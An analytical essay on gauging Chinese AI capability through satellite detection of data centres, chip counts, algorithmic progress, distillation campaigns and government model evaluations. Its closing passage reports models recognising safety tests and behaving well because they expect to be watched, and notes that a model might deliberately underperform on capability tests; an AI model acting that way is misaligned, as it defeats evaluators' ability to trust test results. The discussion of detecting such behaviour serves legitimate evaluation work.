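The conversion is simplest to follow in the other direction. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Its share of the server, the network, power losses and cooling roughly doubles this, to about 1.4 kilowatts (kW). A cluster of 100,000 such chips therefore needs:

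100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 MW

An analyst who finds a 140 MW site can't calculate its computing capacity from power alone, because some chips deliver more computing per watt than others. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the site with the most computing capacity in its catalogue, has 946 MW of IT power for 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kW each. Its figures for Huawei's main site in Inner Mongolia work out at 2.1 kW each. The same power therefore supports about two and a half times as much computing in Tennessee, and guessing the wrong chip could cause a larger error than miscounting the fans. Epoch usually infers the chips from estimates of what the owner had bought by the time the building opened.

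The power estimates are fairly good. Epoch reckons that 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 140 MW would usually mean between 100 and 196 MW. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch once got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, are even harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside. Even an accurate estimate only shows how much power a site could draw, and sites use 60–80% of their capacity on average.

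### What analysts have found at named Chinese sites

Government policy gives some indication of where to look for data centres in China. Since 2021 a government strategy called "Eastern Data Western Computing" has steered data centres towards poorer inland provinces. The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* reports that a target for renewable electricity makes Guizhou and Inner Mongolia especially attractive.

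Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is the best-documented Chinese example. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows it from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. By June 2025 the first building was running. Epoch inferred this from coloured smears over some of the cooling fans. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving blades appear smeared. In March 2026 water vapour was visible above that building's towers but not above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August.

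Epoch AI estimates that these three buildings have 170 MW of IT power and hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Its *AI data centers* puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That corresponds to about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch had estimated the cooling capacity of four buildings, including one not yet open, at 286 MW, and checked this against the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The three figures are close enough that a large error in the power estimate is unlikely.

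The number of chips is less certain. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the site could hold from 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents. That range doesn't account for errors about which chips are inside. Epoch also reduces its estimates by about a quarter because a reported 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are in use. Satellite images can't show which racks are empty, so this correction depends on a local statistic. Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

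Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, Hebei, had 213,211 Nvidia H20 chips as of January 2026, according to Epoch data reproduced in Globaia's *The Build-out*. Epoch usually calculates such numbers from power, and if it did so here, the count is less precise than it looks. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, the chips are equivalent to only about 32,000 H100s, but they would be a seventh of all the H20s that Chinese firms bought legally.

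**Galaxy, Inner Mongolia.** Analysts from the research firm SemiAnalysis visited this campus in September 2026 and reported that the developer, Envision, had built the first 120 MW in under a year and planned 800 MW by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. Al Jazeera found from satellite images that farmland and a small village had become a working first phase in about 15 months, according to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*. It gave higher power figures of nearly 200 MW for the first phase and over 2,000 MW planned. Part of the difference may be that SemiAnalysis counts only IT power, but that can't explain all of it. The site has no central chiller plants, so analysts who estimate power from chillers would need to adapt their method.

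In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and corporate filings to identify 39 data centre projects that local governments in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved in a single quarter. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that the companies involved hoped to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, with around 70% of the computing power in one compound. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* gives a figure of 80,500 chips for a single site, which seems to come from the same estimate, since it is exactly 70% of 115,000.

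These were plans, but by June 2025 at least seven of the projects were under construction or had won contracts to supply computing. People familiar with the American investigations doubted that any smuggling network could deliver so many chips, and US officials put the number of restricted Nvidia chips in China at about 25,000. That objection looks weaker now that later estimates of smuggling run to several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. The documents still don't show that the chips arrived in Xinjiang. Satellite images could help check this, because 115,000 H100s would need about 160 MW of power and enough cooling for that load.

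Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. A few months earlier, only three of the 86 sites it listed were Chinese. Globaia attributes the low Chinese count to the limits of open sources and warns against reading the list as a map of where the computing is.

### What a known building does not reveal

Satellite images probably can't prove that a data centre is for AI, but they can make it more or less likely. At Horinger, two of the three zones have the dense cooling that AI chips need. But a scientific supercomputer or a large cryptocurrency mine also produces a lot of heat in a small space. Appearances can mislead in other ways too, as with Huawei's data centre in Guizhou, which looks like a European town.

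Imagery reveals even less about the workload. In theory, Horinger's chips could reach the illustrative limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks if they all worked on one training run. But the fans would run in much the same way if the chips spent those weeks answering chatbot questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify what chips are doing from their power consumption when a state is trying to mislead the verifier. They were considering measurements taken at the data centre, and satellite images provide much less information.

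The user of a data centre may also be unknown. Epoch often can't tell who rents an American data centre because the contracts are secret. Envision is building Galaxy for two internet companies that SemiAnalysis did not name. A satellite image of the finished building would not show whether the tenant was a shopping platform or the army.

### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten have made the most explicit public estimate of how small a data centre must be to look like ordinary buildings. They assume that each H100-equivalent needs about 1 kW and that nobody is trying to hide the site.

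| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with 10,000 or more AI chips, and that detection gets much harder below that. They base the cut-off on an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of those. There are also many more small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

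A data centre could be deliberately hidden, for example underground or inside another industrial plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could then rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace all but about a million, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

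This ceiling is too loose to be very useful. It is a judgement about how many chips researchers could trace worldwide. A single site with a million H100s would need about 1,400 MW, more than any AI data centre that Epoch has catalogued, so power would probably limit a secret project long before chips did. The range of 10,000 to 100,000 is more plausible but still uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that researchers have hardly investigated concealment. If infrared imaging worked as well as Wasil and colleagues hope, the range would shrink.

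Taken at face value, the range is a problem for verifiers, because even a site at the bottom of it could exceed the illustrative limit within a year. It also weakens the AI Frontiers plan to place inspectors in known laboratories, which relies on satellites and electricity data to cover everywhere else. On these estimates, these methods would find a hidden site like Colossus 2 but could miss one like Horinger.

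Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of a hidden site but not how long it would stay hidden. Construction times give a rough idea of how much warning a verifier might get. The first phase of Galaxy took about 15 months, and Epoch finds that buildings at Horinger take about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. A verifier using satellites would therefore have a year or more to notice a new building, even if the forbidden training run lasted only a month. Satellite images would show much less if a project moved into an existing building.

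### Training spread over several sites

A developer could also divide a run among several smaller sites. If 100,000 H100s were split evenly among twenty sites, each site would have 5,000 chips and draw 7 MW at 1.4 kW per chip, below the level at which Clymer's classifier worked. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as they are legal. They think violators might spread a run over many sites under a ban, so a verifier might have to monitor even fairly small ones.

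The difficulty for the developer is communication. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, and the groups then combine their adjustments to the model's weights before taking the next step. Inside one building this takes a fraction of a second. Between cities it can take minutes, as an example with invented figures shows:

- A model has a trillion weights, and each adjustment takes up two bytes, so a full set is two terabytes.
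- A link that carries 100 gigabits a second needs 160 seconds to send it.
- If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange adjustments after every step, the chips wait about 94% of the time.
- If they exchange adjustments only after every 500 steps, the chips wait about 3% of the time.

Researchers have developed training methods that work in this second way. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the copies are then averaged or otherwise merged. The copies diverge between merges, so the run may need more computation to reach the same quality.

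The size of this penalty at the frontier is unclear. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in such methods to allow many data centres to act as one. The boldest Chinese claim is that a research network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats the figure, but Introl sells data-centre services and offers no independent test. The figure is also not evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model over the network.

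Even a large loss of efficiency might not stop a government from spreading out a training run. If using twenty sites wasted half of the computation, the 100,000 chips would take two months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP instead of one. That would be a serious handicap for a company racing its competitors, but a government that wanted to break an agreement in secret might accept it. However, twenty sites would also need more staff, suppliers and network links than one, and each of these is another chance for someone to notice.

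For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on tracking chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip went to a monitored site, a verifier would only have to search for hidden capacity once, when the agreement began. This argument is persuasive for Nvidia's chips but less so for Huawei's, because the United States cannot track those from the factory without China's cooperation. Until it can, searching for sites remains one of the few ways to check where they go.

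### Why imagery has to guide other collection

Any wide search for hidden sites will produce mostly false alarms, even with a good test. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts have a list of 200 suspicious sites and that two of them are hidden AI clusters. Their test catches 90% of real clusters and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

- real clusters flagged: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- innocent sites flagged: 198 × 0.1 = 19.8
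- total flags: about 22, of which about 8% are real

More than nine in ten of the test's flags are wrong, even though it classifies 90% of sites correctly, because sites without a cluster far outnumber those with one. Smaller clusters make this worse because more buildings could contain them. With 5,000 candidates and the same two clusters, the test would produce about 500 flags, fewer than 1% of them correct, so a government that accused Beijing on the basis of one flag would almost certainly be wrong.

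Further tests can improve the odds considerably. Suppose analysts apply two more tests, each as accurate as the first, but only to the sites that remain:

| After | Real clusters left | Innocent sites left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 1.8 | 19.8 | 8% |
| Second test | 1.6 | 2.0 | 45% |
| Third test | 1.5 | 0.2 | 88% |

The drawback of this improvement is that each test misses some real clusters, and after three rounds the analysts have wrongly cleared about a quarter of them. The improvement also depends on the tests making unrelated mistakes. A cold store might pass for a data centre in a satellite image because of its cooling equipment, and again in the power records because of its steady load, so the second test would add little. Evidence of a different kind, such as a procurement record, an informant or an inspection, is more useful than another satellite image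 of the same site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives imagery a similarly modest role, listing satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to its main methods, which include intelligence work, interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency already combines sources like this in nuclear inspections. It uses satellite images to check what governments have declared and to plan its inspections, and it can then send people to suspicious sites. An American analyst with 22 flagged sites in China could order more images and ask the intelligence agencies for help, but could not send an inspector.

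## How far computing power predicts capability

If American analysts knew the number, type and location of every AI chip in China, they could calculate the largest training run that any Chinese company could carry out, but they would know much less about how good the resulting model would be. According to *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with only about a tenth as much training compute.

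### Why more compute gives better models

A developer with more compute can train a model with more weights, or on more data, or both, and the model usually improves. But each further improvement costs several times as much as the last. Ho and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that the LessWrong post discusses, describe the relation as:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Capability here is a score combined from many tests. A tenfold increase in compute adds k points, and b reflects the quality of the developer's algorithms (its model designs and training methods). If k were 10, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP would add ten points, and the next ten would take 10²⁶ FLOP.

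A chip count helps estimate only the compute in this formula. Even k is uncertain, since Ho and colleagues estimated it from just 12 models, all from the Llama series. Developers also keep changing the other factors by finding better algorithms, training models further after the initial stage, letting models compute for longer before answering, and learning from other developers' models.

### Better algorithms

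Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

The post's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is much higher, at a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Its author took a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index and, for each score, listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how quickly the compute needed to reach that score fell. The median rate across the scores is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is 60.

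These numbers measure different things. The LessWrong estimate is about catching up to a capability that another developer has already reached, and it includes improvements made after pre-training. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible, and they can train on the leader's outputs. We can't infer from either advantage how fast the leader can improve with a fixed amount of compute.

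The catch-up estimate is also fragile. The rates for individual scores range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers prepared them for the tests. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in 2025 and got a median of about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 400, and called it quite unreliable.

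A commenter who criticised the LessWrong method still agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catching up, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year. The post's author settled on an estimate of 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

### What this does to a fixed limit

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, so two governments set that as their limit. The table shows how much compute the same capability would need two years later. The rate of 6 times a year is a middle case between Ho and colleagues' figures of 3 and 10. The last column again assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per H100 at 40% utilisation.

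| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in nine and a half months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 280 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 39 |

The last row is speculative because it assumes that a very uncertain rate holds for two years. But even the 3-times row would be a problem for monitoring, since a site with 1,100 chips would be much harder to find by satellite than one with 10,000.

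Better algorithms change what a given amount of compute can produce, so a run that complies with a compute limit may still yield a capability that the limit was meant to prevent. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, distinguishes this problem from cheating with a secret cluster, which is a problem of detection.

Governments could lower the limit on training computing power every year. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, the limit would have to fall as fast, which would soon bring in many smaller companies and require monitors to watch much smaller sites. Governments would also need to agree on the rate, and published estimates vary so widely that each side could argue for a very different one.

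A fixed compute limit works better if its purpose is to slow the leaders. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years would match one of about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. A company that could also use more compute would advance further.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers now spend much of their compute after pre-training, on reinforcement learning. They give the model a task, such as a hard mathematics problem, let it try many solutions and adjust its weights to favour the ones that work. American firms devote more than half of their compute to such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A limit that covered only pre-training would therefore miss a large part of training. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise from outside, because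 a model generating practice solutions uses chips in much the same way as one answering customers.

A finished model can also perform better if it computes for longer before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on Artificial Analysis's index when it reasoned at length and 41 when it did not, according to a comment on the LessWrong post. Training compute alone would not have predicted that difference. The post argues that the extra cost of running a model rarely matters for the most serious risks, and cites an experiment in which AI-written attacks on software cost about $24 per success. The critic quoted above replied that costs do matter for the hardest tasks models can currently do.

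RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can train individual models close to America's best but has far less compute for using them throughout its economy. A perfect chip count would therefore be a better guide to how many copies of a model China could run than to how good its best model was.

### From 16 times the compute to a 13-month lead

IFP's 13-month estimate is the best-known attempt to turn a compute gap into a lead in time. ChinaTalk also reports IFP's figure for distillation, and the rest is arithmetic:

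1. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings. The 13 months, which IFP bases on how capability has grown with compute in the past, therefore come to three and a quarter months per doubling.
2. Distillation gives back about 6.5 months, or two doublings. This is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.
3. The remaining lead is 6.5 months, close to what testers find.

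Outsiders don't know the compute ratio well, so the table varies it while keeping IFP's figure of three and a quarter months per doubling. The last two columns show how many months distillation and all other factors would have to explain, depending on the actual size of the lead.

| American compute advantage | Lead it implies | To explain if the lead is 6.5 months | To explain if the lead is 8.5 months |
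|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 9.1 months | 2.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 4.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 30 times | 15.9 months | 9.4 months | 7.4 months |

The ratio between the two countries' total stocks of computing power is about seven, and the ratio between their leading laboratories is probably higher. The range is still wide enough that distillation could be the main reason China keeps up or a minor one.

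Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* says that a tenfold compute advantage translates into a lead of about seven months, whereas IFP's rate would give nearly 11. At Transformer's rate, a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of only about eight and a half months, which would leave little for distillation to explain. But Epoch AI also measured a seven-month lead, with distillation already at work, so Transformer's figure may describe the present gap rather than independently estimate the effect of compute.

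IFP based its 6.5-month figure partly on distillation experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. In one experiment of this kind, Hindustan Times reports, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This large gain came from training a weak model on a strong one's output, and it is unclear how much a model near the frontier gains from one slightly ahead of it.

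IFP's sum also omits other ways of following a leader, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride in one another's slipstream. Chinese laboratories can read about new techniques, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. If these methods save them several months, then distillation saves them less than 6.5 months or the compute advantage is worth more than 13 months.

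Testers measure the American lead by comparing models' release dates, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the lead. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another, so nobody can measure the gap for today's best American model until a Chinese model matches it.

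The 13-month figure is best read as a rough central estimate, but it supports the view that China's models are better than its compute alone would predict.

### What American companies and agencies reported in 2026

Much of the evidence for distillation comes from the companies whose models Chinese developers copied. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released information about distillation campaigns. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, described DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, mostly on coding tasks that a model carries out by itself over many steps. In April the White House official Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American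 ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The reported volumes then grew about tenfold. In September Anthropic said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, with Alibaba accounting for 151 million of them. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They also said that Chinese firms get access to American models through a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", and that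 distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The advisory is better evidence that distillation happened than that it was decisive. The agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of messages does not measure how much a model improved. The agencies also say that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give.

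China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was baseless. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, and said American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

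### How much Chinese developers depend on it

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from frontier models give a new model a very good start in learning to reason, but denies that distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that distillation is mainly a necessity for independent start-ups, because they lack the data that large technology groups get from their own products. Anthropic had not publicly accused any of the large groups when that article appeared, and the later accusation against Alibaba weakens the argument, though a company may distil heavily even if it doesn't need to.

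ByteDance offers a rare test of what happens when a company stops distilling other companies' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that ByteDance would not distil them because doing so could help it catch up with the leaders but hardly overtake them. He acknowledged that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes that ByteDance reportedly also wanted to avoid angering the White House. If Zhang is right that the decision set ByteDance back, distillation matters even to a company with plenty of money and data.

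American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. It says early evidence suggests the measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

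No outsider appears to have checked these figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. ChinaTalk says that hiding the reasoning does little to protect a model's coding skills, because customers still need to see the code and the actions the model takes.

If distillation shortens China's lag by 6.5 months and the new defences against it work, the lag should grow towards 13 months over the next year or so. An increase to nine months, the forecast Tom's Hardware reported in November, would be consistent with that estimate. It would not confirm it, because Washington tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time, which could also widen the lag.

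### What American companies can observe

Distillation leaves records in the United States, which makes it more useful to a government following Chinese AI than most other sources of progress. Anthropic could see roughly how much data each campaign collected and which skills it targeted. Alibaba's campaign concentrated on software engineering and long tasks, which suggested, before anyone could test Alibaba's next models, what the company wanted them to do.

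The records are incomplete. Resellers hide who the final customer is, and each American company sees only its own traffic, so the NSA, CISA and FBI want companies to share what they find. A developer can also learn from an open-weight model on its own chips, where nobody else sees it. A company like ByteDance would leave no trace in these records if it keeps to its policy.

Blocking distillation also removes some of this evidence. If traffic from a Chinese developer falls by 95%, the developer may have given up, found another route or stopped needing American models. The US government will probably still prefer to block distillation, because extending its lead matters more than measuring it accurately.

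### Why chips may still be the best early indicator

The strongest reason to keep counting chips is that better algorithms also depend on compute. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. According to ChinaTalk, which cites Epoch's Anson Ho, there is little reason to expect labs with few chips to find improvements faster than labs with many. Chinese developers have made important efficiency advances, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs, but American labs can adopt them too.

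Ideas spread to laboratories that lacked the resources to discover them. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. Chip counts therefore predict who will make the next advance better than they predict who will have it a year later.

Recent events fit the view that compute still limits Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. CNAS (2026) treats distillation as one way Chinese developers make up for a large and growing shortage of compute. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI, though it has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors.

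IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute. Monitoring chips gives earlier warning than testing models, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build and training a model takes months more. If analysts saw a new site for 100,000 chips being built in Inner Mongolia, the US government would have reason to expect larger training runs well before there was a model to test.

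## Testing Chinese models directly

Once a Chinese company releases a model, foreign governments can test its abilities directly instead of inferring them from chips. These tests provide the strongest public evidence of Chinese capability because they measure the model itself and other evaluators can repeat them. Most leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so evaluators can do much more than send them prompts.

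### Testing with and without the weights

CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and running them on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests through Z.ai's online service might give different results. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two well-known tests.

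An evaluator with the weights has a fixed copy of the model that the developer can't monitor or change. The evaluator can read all of the model's reasoning, remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and train it further on a task to reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. If a company offers its model only as an online service, it sees every question, including those meant to stay secret, and it can alter the model between tests or block the evaluator's account.

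Testing a model before its weights are published can make the results less complete and less precise. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but published the weights later, and CAISI and Britain's AISI tested it in between. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the hosting arrangement limited the two agencies to a selection of tests. Their overall cyber score for K3 came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than for other models.

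### What the government tests found

CAISI first tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they trailed American models in performance, cost and security. In November it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. Kimi slightly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems (93.1% against 91.8%), but solved only 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

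CAISI's 2026 results are just as uneven. GPT-5.5, the American model in the last column, came out in April 2026.

| Test | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 39% | 71% |
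| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 42% | 78% |

PortBench is the only test in the table that CAISI keeps secret, and the Chinese models do badly on it. This suggests that Chinese developers prepare their models for public tests. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese models trail by just as much on the hacking challenges, which are public. The mathematics and science tests are also too easy to separate the best models, which all score close to or above 90%.

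The choice of tests can change how far a Chinese model appears to trail American ones. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was about as good as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result. This partly answers the suspicion that the agency has a political agenda, though CAISI chose the tests itself.

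AISI concentrates on hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes two kinds of test that it ran on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro:

- **Short tasks.** Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little experience of hacking, and the hardest usually need ten years of experience.
- **A simulated company network.** The model has to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts.

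On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The finding that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 7 months comes from these comparisons. V4 Pro did worse than that on the network, falling short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best American models for hacking even when new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such simulations.

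Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further but did not close it. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. In a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models managed it in 20 on average. The simulated network has no defenders, so K3's one success shows only that it could attack a small, poorly protected company.

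### How to turn scores into months

CAISI combines its tests with a method that psychologists developed for school exams, called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's scale, 400 more points of ability mean ten times better odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means about 14 times better odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

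The lag is how much earlier an American model with the same ability came out. GPT-5, which CAISI considers similar to V4 Pro, came out in August 2025, eight months before V4 Pro. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score rose by 460 points in those eight months, or roughly 57 a month. CAISI's stated margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way, about half a month of progress at that rate. This margin does not cover the choice of tests, which accounts for the difference between DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's estimate of eight.

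AISI's calculation is simpler. It finds the earliest leading model with a comparable score and subtracts the release dates.

Epoch AI's average of seven months is at the top of AISI's range, but it covers general capability over three years. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones only on hacking and only for two models from 2026, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to give a general figure of four to eight months, but this is also for open-weight models, so it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max. All these estimates make a lag of around half a year plausible, but none is precise enough to distinguish five months from eight.

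### What the tests can miss

Even quick tests lag behind a developer's current work. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came three weeks after the model's release, when Z.ai was probably already working on something better, since it released the model's successor in August.

Tests also understate a model's ability if elicitation, the process of drawing that ability out, is weak. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI did not use Z.ai's recommended wording. Government evaluators have so far published little testing that takes advantage of access to the weights. CAISI left the models' built-in refusals in place, and AISI did not try to optimise its setup for the Chinese models, which it thinks made their scores slightly too low. American models would probably also improve with more effort, so weak elicitation may distort the gap between Chinese and American models less than it distorts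 their scores.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. This is mainly a problem for safety tests, where a model might behave well only because it expects to be watched. A model might also deliberately underperform on a capability test. Evaluators with the weights can check for this by briefly training the model on similar tasks. If its score jumps after a handful of examples, it probably had the ability already.

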